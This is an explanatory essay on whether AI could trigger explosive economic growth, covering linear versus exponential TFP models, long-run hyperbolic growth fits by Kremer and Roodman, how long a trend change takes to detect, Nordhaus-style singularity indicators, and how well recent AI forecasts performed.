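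Critics in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* reply that the linear model wins on recent data mainly because of its assumptions about random errors, and that exponential models do better over longer periods. The error assumptions could matter because shocks in the 2026 paper's linear model shrink relative to TFP. With TFP set at 1 in 1890, a typical yearly shock is 0.069, which was 6.9 percent of TFP in 1890 but is only about 1 percent once TFP has risen sevenfold. In the exponential model, a typical shock is 3.2 percent of TFP throughout. Because the American economy became calmer after the Second World War, the linear model would have an advantage even if both trends were equally good. However, the linear model still won when Jones and colleagues compared the forecasts without considering the predicted size of the shocks.

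They don't claim that growth is exactly linear, and their data couldn't reject a path that curves upward more gently than an exponential. They interpret their result as a β of about one. That follows from the idea production function only if research input is constant, but American research input grew about 5 percent a year. With λ = 1 and the average growth rates for 1948 to 2014, constant increments would imply a β of about 4.7, compared with 3.65 for exponential growth. The higher β would lower r, the returns to research, from 0.27 to 0.21. Linear growth therefore makes an economy-wide explosion look somewhat harder, but r was already low under exponential growth.

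The finding is weaker evidence about a future explosion than it seems, because the size of the increments has jumped before. Philippon dates the jumps to the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. In the American data, the yearly increment rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, and neither model predicted the rise. In the version of the paper published with the National Bureau of Economic Research, Jones and colleagues make the narrower claim that American growth is "conditionally additive". Automated research could cause another jump, and no one could predict it from the decades of straight-line growth before it.

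### Accelerating growth over thousands of years

Over much longer periods, growth has clearly sped up. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years. Economists describe this with the equation

growth rate of y = s·y^B

where y is the size of the population or the world economy, s sets the pace and B is the percentage rise in the growth rate when y rises by one percent. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If it is positive, y reaches a singularity.

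Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, recounts how Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted this equation to two thousand years of population data in 1960 and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has now passed. The equation fitted the past well but failed almost as soon as it was published. Births per woman halved between the early 1950s and the late 2010s, and population growth has slowed to about 1 percent a year.

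Michael Kremer gave the equation an economic explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Better technology then feeds more people. Using population estimates from a million years ago to 1960, Kremer found a B of 1.22, so a doubling of the population more than doubled its growth rate.

Roodman objects that Kremer's method assumes random errors in growth rates are equally large whether growth is measured over a few years or many centuries. Roodman's own model lets shocks accumulate over time, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift all later history. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, it gives a B of 0.55 (standard error 0.05), which means that each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. In the fitted model, the median date for the singularity is 2047,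 and the probability that it never comes is about 10^−69.

That last number is conditional on the equation being right, which is the main thing in doubt. The fit is also suspiciously close. Most observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but only a fifth should if the model has the right amount of randomness. One possible reason is that the early figures are smooth reconstructions that leave out most of the real ups and downs.

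The early data are a serious weakness because small errors in them greatly change the growth rate. A population that reached 5 million after five thousand years grew 0.0045 percent a year if it started at 4 million, but four times as fast if it started at 2 million. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that people can reasonably dispute the data's reliability, but think the accelerating model still captures important features of history. Roodman mentions that the record could also be fitted as a series of exponential phases for toolmaking, farming and industry, in which case growth accelerated a few times rather than continuously.

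American output per person has grown about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no sign of the acceleration that Roodman's model predicts. Erdil and Besiroglu's explanation is that richer societies stopped having more children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. AI workers would restore the link, since extra output could be spent on more of them. This is plausible, but Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed steady. A rising share of people doing research could have made up the difference for a while.

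Growth can also explode in the historical model without high returns to research. In Roodman's example, some output is invested in capital, population and education, whose exponents in the production function add up to 0.9, so growth explodes if r exceeds 0.1. Roodman's reworking of Bloom and colleagues' estimates gives an r of 0.25.

### How long a change in trend takes to show

If AI did raise TFP growth, the yearly figures might not show it for a long time. Suppose growth each year equals a trend plus random noise with standard deviation σ, independent from year to year. The average over n years then has a standard error of σ/√n. If the old trend is known exactly, a rise of Δ points reaches two standard errors when

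n = 4·(σ/Δ)²

If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, it takes nine years of data to detect a one-point rise in the trend. But in the exponential model of Jones and colleagues, the standard deviation for the actual US series is 3.2 points, so detecting the same rise would take 41 years.

| Noise in annual growth | Trend rises 1 point | Trend rises 3 points | Trend rises 10 points |
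|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 4 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.5 points | 9 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3.2 points | 41 years | 5 years | 1 year |

The 3.2 figure comes from data for 1890 to 2022 (excluding 1942–46). That period includes the Depression, so 41 years is probably too pessimistic for today's calmer economy. The linear model's shocks are about 1 percent of current TFP, which gives the four years in the top row. However, a real one-point rise has only a 50 percent chance of passing the two-standard-error mark by the date in the table. Reaching an 80 percent chance takes about twice as long.

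Nine years is longer than the six years between the automation of software research and a singularity in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. But in an explosion, growth would keep rising by more than one point. If the explosion added 1 point to growth in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth, the cumulative increase would pass two standard errors in the third year with noise of 1.5 points and in the fourth with noise of 3.2. Annual data would therefore show an explosion before it ended, but perhaps only halfway through, and the first estimates would arrive a few months after that.

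### Nordhaus's tests and the Stanford tracker

Other variables should change as an explosion approaches. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) derived tests from a model in which "information capital" (computers and software) gradually replaces labour.

Capital's share of income is central to the model because it determines how much capital growth adds to output growth. Capital growth of 10 percent adds 4 percentage points when the share is 0.4 and 8 points when it is 0.8. If firms can easily substitute machines for people (an elasticity of substitution above one), the share rises as machines multiply, and growth speeds up. The acceleration can take a long time to become obvious. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves 10 percent a year, growth takes off only after about 70 years.

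Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, although two of six tests were positive. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information capital's share of all capital. But at the rate it was then rising, capital's share of income would not reach 80 percent until about 2100, which is roughly when growth in the model passes 20 percent a year.

AI has improved enormously since then, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. The lab launched its indicators in June 2026, keeping three of Nordhaus's tests and dropping the other three.

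| Nordhaus's test | Nordhaus's result | In the Stanford tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Machines substitute easily for labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, could go either way |
| Information capital's share of capital is rising | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the series |
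| Productivity growth is missing from the accounts | Negative | Dropped for now, hard to measure |

The capital–output ratio is ambiguous because it may rise at first, as firms build many data centres before AI raises output much, and fall later, as each unit of capital produces more and more.

With the lab's additions, the tracker has twelve indicators. Their readings around the launch were:

- **Strong evidence:** capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business capital
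- **Mild evidence:** computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment, software as a share of software and research capital, and growth in electricity generation
- **Neutral:** growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use, the ten-year real interest rate, and two measures of how much of an industry's revenue ends up with owners of capital

The last two measures trace payments through the supply chain. Suppose a chip factory pays half of its revenue to the owners of its capital, a fifth to its workers and the rest to suppliers, who pay half of what they receive to owners of capital. Capital's total share is then 50 + 15, or 65 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines without human labour. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, which is evidence against chipmaking being close to full automation.

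To rate an indicator, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates how much the indicator fluctuated up to 2019, then simulates how it might have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A one-year average above 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one above 95 percent counts as strong evidence. Of the twelve indicators, two or three would on average reach at least the mild threshold by chance, and five do. But the two with strong evidence were already rising before modern AI. The lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence by measuring from 2010. It says it sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present".

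### Faster signals

The mild readings come mostly from investment data, which should respond before output does. Investment is quick to measure but reflects what companies hope AI will earn. Computing equipment has only just regained the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s, after an internet boom that led to a crash rather than explosive growth. Chip output also reflects those hopes, though it is closer to the feedback loop. Sales of AI computing power are growing very fast, but an explosion in chip production would require the growth rate itself to keep rising.

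Electricity generation is harder to inflate with optimism, because someone has to use the power. But electric cars and hot summers also raise it, and if chips become more efficient, computation can grow without a matching rise in electricity use.

A falling labour share would be a more distinctive sign of an explosion. Trammell and Korinek find that in most models of full automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero as growth speeds up. In one exception, machines multiply rapidly but labour still accounts for a fixed share of the cost of making consumer goods. Consumption then grows fast while labour's share of income stays constant, so a stable share doesn't completely rule out an explosion. The share can also fall for other reasons, such as firms gaining market power.

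Interest rates are the only one of these signals that could move years ahead. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. The standard equation, which Trammell and Korinek use in another form, is

real interest rate = δ + η·g

where δ measures impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose investors expected 2 percent growth for six years and then 30 percent for four. Their average expectation over ten years would be about 13 percent. With η = 1, the ten-year real rate would be 11 points higher than usual.

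In the tracker, the ten-year real interest rate is somewhat high but within its normal range. Investors therefore don't seem to expect explosive growth within a decade. Government borrowing and demand for data centres could explain a modest rise equally well. The rate also reflects only what investors believe, so it is useful only if they are good at forecasting AI.

### How AI forecasts have done

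Recent forecasts of AI progress have been poor, mostly because they were too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

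| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

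The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

Other forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts for several other tests were fairly close, but the median for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. So whether Todd's "almost everyone" is accurate depends on which surveys one counts and how far ahead people were forecasting.

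Nearly all the forecasts that Todd could score were about benchmarks or revenue. None were about r, algorithmic efficiency or a change in TFP growth, so we can't use their errors to determine which takeoff model is right. The errors also don't show that progress is accelerating. Todd attributes many of the misses to AI staying on a faster trend that began in 2024, whereas forecasters had expected it to fall partway back to the old one. Steady progress on the faster trend would have been enough to beat their forecasts.

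Economic forecasts were also easier to get right. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had any. Their accuracy doesn't help distinguish a model in which AI transforms the economy in the 2030s from one in which it never does, because both predict no large effects by 2026.
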